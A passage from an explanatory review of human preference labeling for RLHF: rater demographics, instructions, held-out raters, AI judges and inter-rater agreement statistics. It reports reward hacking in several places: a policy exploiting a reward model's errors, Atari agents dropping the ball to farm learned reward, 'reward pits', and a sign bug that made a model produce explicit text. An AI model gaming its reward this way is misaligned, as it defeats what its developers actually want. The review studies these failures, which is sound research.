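| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Most common ethnicities | White 43%, Southeast Asian 24% | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32% |
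| University degree | 85% | 89% |

One respondent makes up about five percentage points, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. Fewer than half of the InstructGPT team may have answered. The categories are also imprecise. Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Bangladesh is in South Asia, which does not appear among the ethnicities in the results. Bangladeshi respondents may have picked the nearest option. The respondents were still clearly mostly young and educated, and Ouyang and colleagues say their raters do not represent everyone who uses the models or is affected by them.

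They kept the group small so they could communicate closely with people doing the task full-time. A larger, more varied group would have been harder to train in this way.

### Do other raters like the model too?

A model trained on a group's choices will tend to produce outputs that group likes. If the same people then compare it with an older model, they may prefer it because it has picked up their habits. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". In their project, for example, raters liked the copied summaries far more than the researchers did. The researchers also judged outputs themselves throughout the project. They knew they would try to be honest, but felt uneasy about publishing most of these results because they were assessing their own work.

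As a check, Ouyang and colleagues used a group of held-out raters who had supplied no training data. They came from the same vendors as the training raters but had not taken the screening test. The held-out raters liked InstructGPT about as much as the training raters did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did, so the screening had evidently not selected an unusually consistent group.

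A separate experiment tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they were not trained on. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three training runs each. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' margin over chance was about seven eighths as large for unseen raters as for the raters they had trained on.

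Both results are good evidence that InstructGPT was not just catering to the personal tastes of a few contractors. They are much weaker evidence that it had learned nothing undesirable from them, because a new rater can have the same bad habits as an old one. A simple model makes the difference clearer. Let rater $i$'s view of how much the model has improved be

$$g_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the real improvement, $b$ comes from habits that all the raters share, and $e_i$ comes from the person's own taste. Suppose that for the training raters these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is 1.0, and by the Bradley-Terry formula they prefer the new model 73% of the time. The personal tastes of held-out raters do not favor the model on average, so their total is 0.9 and they prefer it 71% of the time. Judges without the shared habit would see an improvement of only 0.5 and prefer it 62% of the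 time. The held-out raters would seem to confirm the result, although 40% of the improvement seen by the training raters comes from a shared habit.

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Another crowdworker who doesn't click on links would make the same mistake. InstructGPT's held-out raters came from the same vendors as the training raters and used the same labeling interface. Neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both could misunderstand what a customer wanted.

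At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues ran a similar test with reward models in place of people. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy to maximize the score from one of them. For roughly the first 150,000 training samples, both models' scores rose together. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, which means the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors. Comparing the two scores is useful for deciding when to stop training. But both halves came from the same workforce, so if those raters liked broken links, both reward models would probably learn to score them highly too.

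### Specialists and AI raters in 2026

Asking an expert in the subject is one way to catch a habit that raters share. A doctor may notice a dangerous mistake in a well-written answer that most people would prefer. AI companies now hire many experts, but often ask them to write down what a good answer must contain, either in addition to choosing between two answers or instead of it.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes this work at Mercor, which sells training data. A writer who uses the name Katya got a job there after AI had automated much of her field, content marketing. After an AI system interviewed her, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists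 of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

According to 凤凰网, the change came because training on ratings had produced chatbots that were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough. A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write one.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this part of the industry as office professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor's figure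 covers everyone working through the platform, so it doesn't show how many people still give ordinary preference labels.

General rating work still exists. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and her next job was to grade a chatbot's conversations with real users on criteria such as tone and whether it followed instructions. Managers at Mercor, a vendor with a managed workforce, referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". By contrast, the summarization raters of 2020 could discuss a difficult case with OpenAI's researchers in a video call.

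*ARISE-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, drew its specialists from the researchers' colleagues rather than from a vendor. Three wrote the criteria for travel planning, and three wrote those for research and academic writing. Each criterion had to be a single claim that someone could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing. For example, "The hotel costs no more than the user's limit of $150 a night" would qualify, but "The plan is affordable" would not. A language model could check the hotel criterion as well as a person could.

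Language models can also make the whole comparison. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model writes two responses and an AI judge picks one, using principles people wrote. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that the AI judge does. If 75% of people would choose a short answer over a long one but the judge chooses it only 60% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.4 between them instead of 1.1.

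Many developers still use some human labels to maintain the quality of the AI ones. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, uses human-checked "gold" labels. Statisticians have also studied when a small amount of good human data can correct a large amount of biased AI data.

Held-out raters are even less of a safeguard when the raters are AI judges, because a second copy of the same judge has all the biases of the first, while two people from the same vendor at least have different tastes. A developer who trains a model on one judge's choices needs people, or at least a very different AI system, to check whether the model has improved.

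## What were raters told, and how did the instructions shape what was learned?

Raters' instructions grew from a sentence or two about each task in 2017 to definitions, an order of priority and rules for exceptions by 2022. Several behaviors that the systems learned can be traced to particular lines in these instructions, including some effects that the writers did not foresee. Raters also added their own ideas, which helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

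### Rules for judging a two-second clip

Christiano and colleagues published the full instructions they gave their contractors. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and a short guide explained what counted as better in each task. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, its center had to move to the right, and moving left was worse than standing still. If two clips were roughly tied on this, the contractor was to choose the one with the higher center.

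Some guides went further and specified the shape of the reward. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. According to the guide, being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance. If one arm stays 2 cm away for the whole clip and another spends half the clip at 0 cm and half at 4 cm, both average 2 cm. A reward that is linear in distance, as the paper describes the benchmark's rewards, scores them equally. Under the guide, the steady arm is better, as it would be with a penalty on squared distance (4 against an average of 8). A person following the guide would therefore sometimes disagree with the synthetic oracle even if neither made a mistake.

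Atari contractors first played the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They then received a line or two of instructions on each game, for example that in BeamRider shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad.

Contractors rating robot and Atari clips had to judge only what the clip showed. For Atari, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, whether it had more lives, and whether it had reached a later level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, and as "definitely bad" if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying.

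With this rule, Christiano and colleagues were in effect asking people to choose the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they do, based only on the steps in the two clips. If a contractor instead prefers a clip because the agent played well earlier and still has three lives, the model attributes that preference to whatever is on the screen during the clip.

### Help and harm from partial credit

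Human labels had an advantage on the Ant task, apparently because they favored an upright posture, which the researchers had told contractors to put first. Their guide ranked the height of the robot's center second and used speed to the right only to break ties. The benchmark's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this simple bonus turned out to be less useful. The contractors' labels and the oracle's were therefore based on different goals, so the result is not evidence that people judge robots better than programs do. An oracle programmed with the contractors' guide might have done just as well.

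The contractors' guide for Enduro listed only two goals for the agent, passing cars and avoiding being passed. The contractors also gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, which was their own idea and helped.

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the same tendency caused problems in Pong and Breakout, where contractors cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring points. Suppose the reward model learns to assign 1 to a hit and −0.5 to a lost ball. An agent that faces a difficult return can then let the ball drop and make an easy hit after the restart, for a net reward of 0.5. Ibarz and colleagues report that dropping the ball did sometimes yield more learned reward for this reason.

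In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked clips down when the character died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior in a game that requires a lot of exploration. For example, an agent rewarded for walking toward a ladder may earn the most by repeatedly stepping back and walking toward it again.

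The instructions may partly explain the contractors' mistakes. The 2017 guide to Breakout lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking the blocks, and the 2017 instructions describe dying as definitely bad. Ibarz and colleagues say that they repeated the instruction about visible outcomes. If they also passed on the rest of the text, contractors who rewarded contact in Breakout and punished death in Montezuma's Revenge were following instructions. But the Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past a paddle, so the preference for contact there looks like the contractors' own, perhaps because a 1.7-second clip can easily show a hit without showing who won the point.

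### A few bullet points and some examples

Ziegler and colleagues wrote two to five bullet points of instructions for each of the 2019 language tasks. Raters choosing the most "vividly descriptive" text were told to count physical details and ignore abstract facts. The instructions described a good summary of a Reddit post as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the post. For news articles, a summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. This rule favors copying quotations exactly, but raters' preference for copied sentences extended far beyond quotations.

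The bullet points did not explain how to weigh one fault against another. If one summary leaves out the main point and another gets a name wrong, a rater has to decide which is worse. Ziegler and colleagues themselves found it hard to make such choices consistently. They suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

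Raters also learned from comparisons that the researchers had already answered, about 50 for the style tasks, so the written instructions did not fully define the job. For instance, the paper says raters were told to penalize redundancy, but none of the bullet points mentions it. Raters must have learned this from the examples or from Scale, if they learned it at all. In the style tasks, raters judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the training penalty for moving away from the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

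### How a ban on explicit text became a target

In the task about positive and happy text, raters were told to treat sexually explicit or offensive writing as "strongly negative" and not choose it even if it was cheerful. Raters only pick the best of four texts, so they cannot give a text a low score directly, but the reward model learns to give low scores to texts that are rarely chosen. If the other three texts each score 0, a text that raters choose 10% of the time gets a score of about −1.1, and one that they choose 1% of the time gets about −3.5. Raters should hardly ever choose an explicit text, so it gets the lowest score, below even gloomy texts, which they sometimes choose because the others are gloomier.

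This is why the sign error of 2019 produced a model that wrote only explicit text while the researchers slept. The policy normally maximizes $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Reversing the whole expression would give $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which pays the policy for drifting away from ordinary language. As OpenAI explains, a reversed reward usually produces gibberish. The same bug also flipped the penalty, so the policy in effect maximized

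$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The gloomy text in the example is now worth 1.1 and the explicit text 3.5, while the penalty still keeps the writing fluent.

The raters had done nothing wrong. A reward model has to recognize banned content to enforce a ban, and a single error in the code caused that content to be rewarded instead of penalized. Without the rule, the same bug would probably have produced very sad stories.

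### Ranked criteria for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues told their raters that a good summary should faithfully convey the post to someone who can read only the summary. Their instructions included answers to common questions and a list of six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. There was no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and raters were to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. When raters scored summaries instead of comparing them, they used rubrics for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

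The trained models turned out much as this ranking would suggest. They beat the models trained only on human examples on all four scales, most clearly on coverage, and they tended to write longer summaries. Because conciseness ranked near the bottom, a summary that used a few more words to include another important fact would usually have won. The researchers call their decision about how to balance length and coverage arbitrary. They did not try a different ranking, so the match between criteria and results suggests but does not prove that the ranking caused the results.

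Raters gave 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written references. The references came from Reddit users who had never seen the raters' criteria, while the model had trained on tens of thousands of choices based on those criteria. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from fitting this particular definition of a good summary.

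### InstructGPT changes the order of priorities

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed instructions that would work for almost any request. They wanted answers that help users solve their task, do not make up facts or mislead, and do not cause physical, psychological or social harm. They described these aims to raters as "helpful, truthful, and harmless".

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed, and makes clear that they plan to use it on a neighbor. A detailed answer would be helpful and truthful but harmful. When labeling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first, so they should have preferred the detailed answer. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so they should have preferred a refusal. The evaluation guide made an exception for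 an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluations reflected what they really cared about. Putting harmlessness first during training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a user, a difficult design question they left to later work.

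When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. When prompted to be biased, it produced more toxic outputs than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In both cases it did what the user wanted, which fits the order of priorities used in training.

Most requests don't force a choice between being helpful, truthful and harmless, which helps explain why a model trained under one order of priorities did so well when raters judged it under another. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for generated text or for brainstorming, and a list of ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career can easily be all three. We can therefore learn little from the overall preference for InstructGPT about the rare requests where the order matters.

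### Experiments on the instructions themselves

None of these projects varied the instructions while keeping everything else the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran that test with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants how a van on a grid gains and loses points, then asked them to compare pairs of paths that began on the same square. Because participants knew the scoring, the researchers could check which rule their choices followed.

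One rule is partial return, the total number of points collected along the path, which is what the 2017 formula assumes people compare. Another is regret, the amount that the path's decisions cost compared with the best possible play. In a game without chance,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the best total still obtainable from a square and $\sum r$ is the partial return.

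Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. The van starts four moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 46. On path A, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. It has −1 points and can still earn 43, for a total of 42, so its regret is 46 − 42 = 4. On path B, it drives three moves toward the goal. It has −3 points and can still earn 49, for a total of 46, so its regret is 0. Someone who judges by partial return prefers A, while someone who judges by regret prefers B.

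The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group nudged toward choosing by either partial return or regret. In one experiment, with 124 participants, they showed each path's partial return or regret. This was only a proof of concept, because a real project has no known reward from which to calculate these values. In another, they taught participants to calculate one of the two and choose by it, with practice and feedback. In a variation, participants applied this training to a different game. In the last experiment, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). The training experiments had 10 people per group, and the question experiment had 9.

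The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return, control | Partial return, nudged | Regret, control | Regret, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

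Changing only the question's wording moved people about ten points toward partial return, though the regret question had no clear effect. Training had a larger effect, but the trained groups also saw a new question, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the experiment does not separate the effect of training from that of wording. Training people to use regret did not carry over to a different game. Those participants found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

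The differences are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The tests on these shares treat the hundreds of choices in each group as independent, but in the smaller experiments each group's choices came from only nine or ten people, and one person's choices tend to be similar.

The control groups matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment, so people left to themselves seem to consider where a path is leading. The 2017 instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw, which probably worked against this natural habit. The Enduro contractors who rewarded an agent for closing in on a car were following it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly warned the people they trained on partial return not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score more later.

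Treiman and colleagues found that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it a norm. The 2017 Atari instructions began by telling contractors that they would be "trying to teach an AI to play Atari games". This framing may have encouraged them to give the partial credit that helped in Enduro.

Instructions can also have an effect the researchers did not intend. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers wrote a question to make people compare the outcomes they could expect from each path, including the luck of the exit. The question instead moved their answers significantly toward regret. Labels that followed the assumed rule more closely usually produced a better reward, but when people were trained on partial return, the matching formula learned worse rewards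 from their labels than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial return.

### Whose judgment do the labels record?

Detailed rules make it easier for different raters to give the same answer, but that answer may not reflect what they think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the people they had trained how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 among those taught regret and 4.2 among those taught partial return. Both groups still followed their rule in about 75% of choices, so a developer looking only at the labels could not have told which group agreed with its rule more.

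In a passage that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that with InstructGPT "we are aligning to our preferences", partly because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. Anthropic left more room for the raters' views by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Even when instructions are vague, the labels may not record what raters really think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* criticizes a line in the InstructGPT instructions that asks raters to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards, and if they read it differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of these standards. The criticism of that line is fair but a little harsh on the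 project as a whole, since raters also had definitions of the three terms and could ask the researchers for clarification.

Decades of research on surveys and behavior show that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI systems. If a rater has no settled view on whether a joke is offensive, removing the rules does not uncover one, and the label may instead depend on the wording of the question or the other answer on the screen.

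How detailed the instructions should be therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting the task into separate questions and treating them differently. To answer "Which best fits company policy?", raters need a written policy, and the developer can correct a rater who misapplies it. With "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", the developer is collecting evidence about other people, so a long rulebook would defeat the purpose. The InstructGPT raters ranked whole answers, so a single choice could combine a judgment about facts, a reading of OpenAI's rules and a personal sense of what is offensive.

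## How often do raters agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

When two people compare the same pair of texts from a language model, they typically choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Carelessness accounts for part of the disagreement, but much of it comes from close comparisons and from people wanting different things. A high agreement rate doesn't show that the raters are right, because raters who share a bad habit also agree often.

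### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate, or raw agreement, is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same option. It depends heavily on the number of options. Two people who pick at random agree half the time on pairs, but only a quarter of the time if each has to pick the best of four. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

$$A = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the observed rate and $c$ is the rate expected from guessing. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people agree on 70% of pairs, the corrected value is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If they agree on the best of four options 70% of the time, it is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

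The last column of the table applies this formula to the published rates, with chance at 25% for four options and 50% for two.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, happy text | Two raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and rater | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
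| | Researcher and rater | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two training raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

The 2019 figures come from an appendix to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, and the main text contradicts them. The main text says that the authors agreed with Scale's raters 38% of the time on happy text and 46% on summaries, but the appendix gives these as the rates between pairs of raters. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it lists each pairing separately, with margins of error, and explains where the numbers come from. For 5% of all queries, the researchers collected answers from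 five different raters. Two authors then each answered the same 100 of these queries, so the rates that involve an author are uncertain by about five percentage points.

The table omits the experiments with games and simulated robots, for which Christiano and colleagues reported no agreement rate. They assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, which means about 5% of answers on easy pairs would be wrong.

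A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reported mistakes in 5% to 10% of human labels. Two people who make independent mistakes at those rates would agree on roughly 82% to 90% of comparisons, which is higher than any agreement rate for text in the table. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the synthetic oracle's labels at the same rates, performance changed little in most games but dropped substantially in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few pairs of clips give the reward model useful information, which probably makes each wrong label more harmful.

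### How raw rates mislead

Corrected for chance, agreement among OpenAI's researchers on which summary was best was about the same in 2020 (0.46) as in 2019 (0.48), although the raw rate rose from 61% to 73%. Corrected agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 to 0.54, which fits the effort that the 2020 project put into training its raters.

These agreement rates are still only roughly comparable. The 2019 raters had to pick one of four texts even if they saw no difference, while Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. Leaving out ties raises the agreement rate. If two people agree on 64 of 80 clear comparisons and 10 of 20 toss-ups, they agree 74% of the time overall, but 80% without the toss-ups.

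Correcting for the number of options doesn't make the two tasks equivalent either. If two of four summaries are obviously bad and the other two are equally good, raters who choose at random between the good ones agree half the time, for a corrected value of 0.33. If they saw only the two good ones, they would still agree half the time, but the corrected value would be 0.

The 77% for 2020 also covers only a subset of the data, pairs of summaries from a single imitation-trained model, which the researchers chose because they had labeled more of these themselves. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward models, they estimated that raters agreed with them 73% of the time. In the table, raters agreed with researchers more often (77%, plus or minus two points) than researchers agreed with each other (73%, plus or minus four), but the difference could easily be chance.

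Agreement depended strongly on which summaries people compared. The weakest raters matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. The best raters matched them about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, where one summary came from an imitation-trained model and the other was the human-written reference. The researchers' agreement with each other also ranged from 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest. Agreement can therefore fall during a project because the model has improved and both of its answers are now good, even if the raters have not become worse.

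Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is still low. Bai and colleagues based it on about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. But they had already removed comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so comparisons that the crowdworkers found close can't explain the low rate. More likely, the rate was low because the researchers had not selected or trained crowdworkers to agree with them.

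Correcting for chance can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged individual comments from peer reviews of research papers. Two experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's comment was correct. Cohen's kappa, a widely used chance-corrected measure, was 0.12 for these judgments, which the paper labels "slight" agreement. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

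The two measures define chance agreement differently. If both experts call 90% of comments correct, Cohen's method calculates how often two people answering at those rates would match by luck, which is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82% of the time. Gwet's method puts chance agreement at $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%. This difference mostly disappears in preference comparisons. If the two texts appear in random order, people choose the left one about half the time, so both methods put chance agreement at about 50%.

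### Would a vote of three be better?

One way to deal with unreliable labels is to ask several people and take the majority choice. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on comparisons that several of their raters had answered. A single rater's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters matched it 77% of the time.

A simple model predicts nearly the same gain. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each person, researchers included, finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

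$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

This gives $p \approx 0.83$. A vote of three is right if at least two of the three people are right:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

The vote should then match a researcher about 78% of the time ($0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17$), compared with the observed 77%. Even a vote of a thousand people would match a single researcher only 83% of the time, because the researcher makes mistakes too.

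The improvement from voting suggests that many of the disagreements concerned pairs on which most people leaned the same way. If everyone had instead seen the right answer in 44% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would also have agreed 72% of the time. But voting doesn't make random guesses more accurate, so the match with the researchers would have stayed at 72%.

The minority may have been expressing a real preference rather than making an error. The arithmetic is the same if 83% of people really prefer one summary, and in that case the vote removes the preferences of about one person in six.

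The project still usually bought one label per comparison, in order to collect as many comparisons as possible. Information theory shows why this was reasonable. A label that is always right about an even choice carries one bit of information. One that is right with probability $p$ carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is about 0.35 at 83% and 0.61 at 92%. Three labels on three different pairs therefore carry about 1.04 bits in total, while three labels on the same pair, reduced to a majority vote, carry 0.61. The reward model does much of the work of a vote anyway, because correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one.

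Voting makes more sense for comparing finished models, because random mistakes pull every result toward 50%. Ziegler and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,024 test items and counted the majority's choice.

The same reasoning helps explain why leaving out the weaker raters' labels did not improve the reward model in 2020. Under the simple model, a rater who matches the researchers only 65% of the time is still right about 73% of the time, and each of that rater's labels still carries about 0.15 bits, less than half the average. Removing labels helps if they are close to random or wrong in a consistent direction. Stiennon and colleagues used cleaner labels for one purpose, choosing between finished reward models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected the rater's labels to match the researchers' 80% of the time, and they tested the reward models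 only on labels above that level.

A model can predict a person's choices more often than another person would agree with them, though researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate between people as an upper limit. In the example, two raters agree 72% of the time, but a system that always gave the right answer would match a single rater 83% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models matched the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as another rater would have, so they probably still had room to improve. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes.

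### Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but they gave no figures. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured consistency in machine translation and found a much smaller difference between comparing and scoring.

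Kreutzer and colleagues used 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks, two for each sentence. Sixteen university students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the pairs, with the option of stating no preference. Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, to test whether they agreed with themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and, for scores, counts 5 against 1 as a worse disagreement than 5 against 4.

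Alpha between different students was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons, so the two were about equally unreliable. Some students gave higher scores than others or used more of the scale. After Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted each student's scores to the same average and spread, alpha rose to 0.28. Comparisons can't be adjusted this way because choices have no average to correct, even when one student always forgives clumsy grammar and another never does.

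People were more consistent with themselves, at 0.40 for scores and 0.51 for comparisons. This suggests an advantage for comparisons, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The students also found comparing slightly easier. Those who gave scores struggled to weigh different kinds of errors against each other, while those who compared had trouble when the translations were similar or similarly bad.

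Kreutzer and colleagues then separated the effect of inconsistent raters from that of hard material. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent scorers raised alpha for the adjusted scores from 0.28 to 0.51, and keeping the five most self-consistent raters for comparisons raised it from 0.24 to 0.39. When they instead removed the translations that raters disagreed about most, while keeping at least 70% of the material, alpha rose to 0.32 for scores and 0.35 for comparisons. Both inconsistent raters and hard items evidently mattered, but the gains from removing translations partly follow from the method, since dropping the items people disagree about is bound to raise agreement.

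A reward model trained on the adjusted scores also tracked translation quality better than one trained on comparisons. Training the translation system with it raised the system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by more than one point. In an earlier project on an e-commerce site, 148,000 star ratings from users had produced disappointing results, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Ratings of 800 translations by students who had agreed to do the job carefully were apparently more useful than all those casual ratings.

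This is a small study of one task, so it doesn't show that later projects should have collected scores. People can count the errors in a translation, which may give a five-point scale a fairly stable meaning, but a robot's half-finished backflip has no similar errors to count. Still, comparisons are clearly not always more reliable than scores.

### Carelessness, close calls and different tastes

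A careless rater skims and misses an invented fact. An attentive rater may choose differently from one day to the next when neither answer is clearly better. Two attentive raters can each be sure of their choice and still disagree because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) says developers should reduce disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, which it calls noise, and record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, which it calls signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the people, and adds that these can interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently, so their disagreement is not just random error. The paper also distinguishes random variation from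 systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict.

Asking people the same question twice helps to tell these apart, because people who are careless or undecided change their answers more often than people with settled tastes. In the translation study, the students agreed with themselves (0.51 for comparisons) much more than with each other (0.24). Random slips alone would have lowered both figures about equally, so some of the disagreement must reflect lasting differences in how the students judged.

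OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of summary comparisons after discussing them with each other, compared with 73% in the main sample. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from overlooked details or different readings of the criteria. But one colleague may have persuaded another, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that they wanted the same thing from the start.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people compared every pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper inferred preferences from the differences in scores. It counted a pair as divided if people preferred opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.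 Chance-corrected agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
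| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or made-up facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, somebody asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53, and sensible people could choose either. In another example, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One answer describes the database, while the other starts responding as if it were one.

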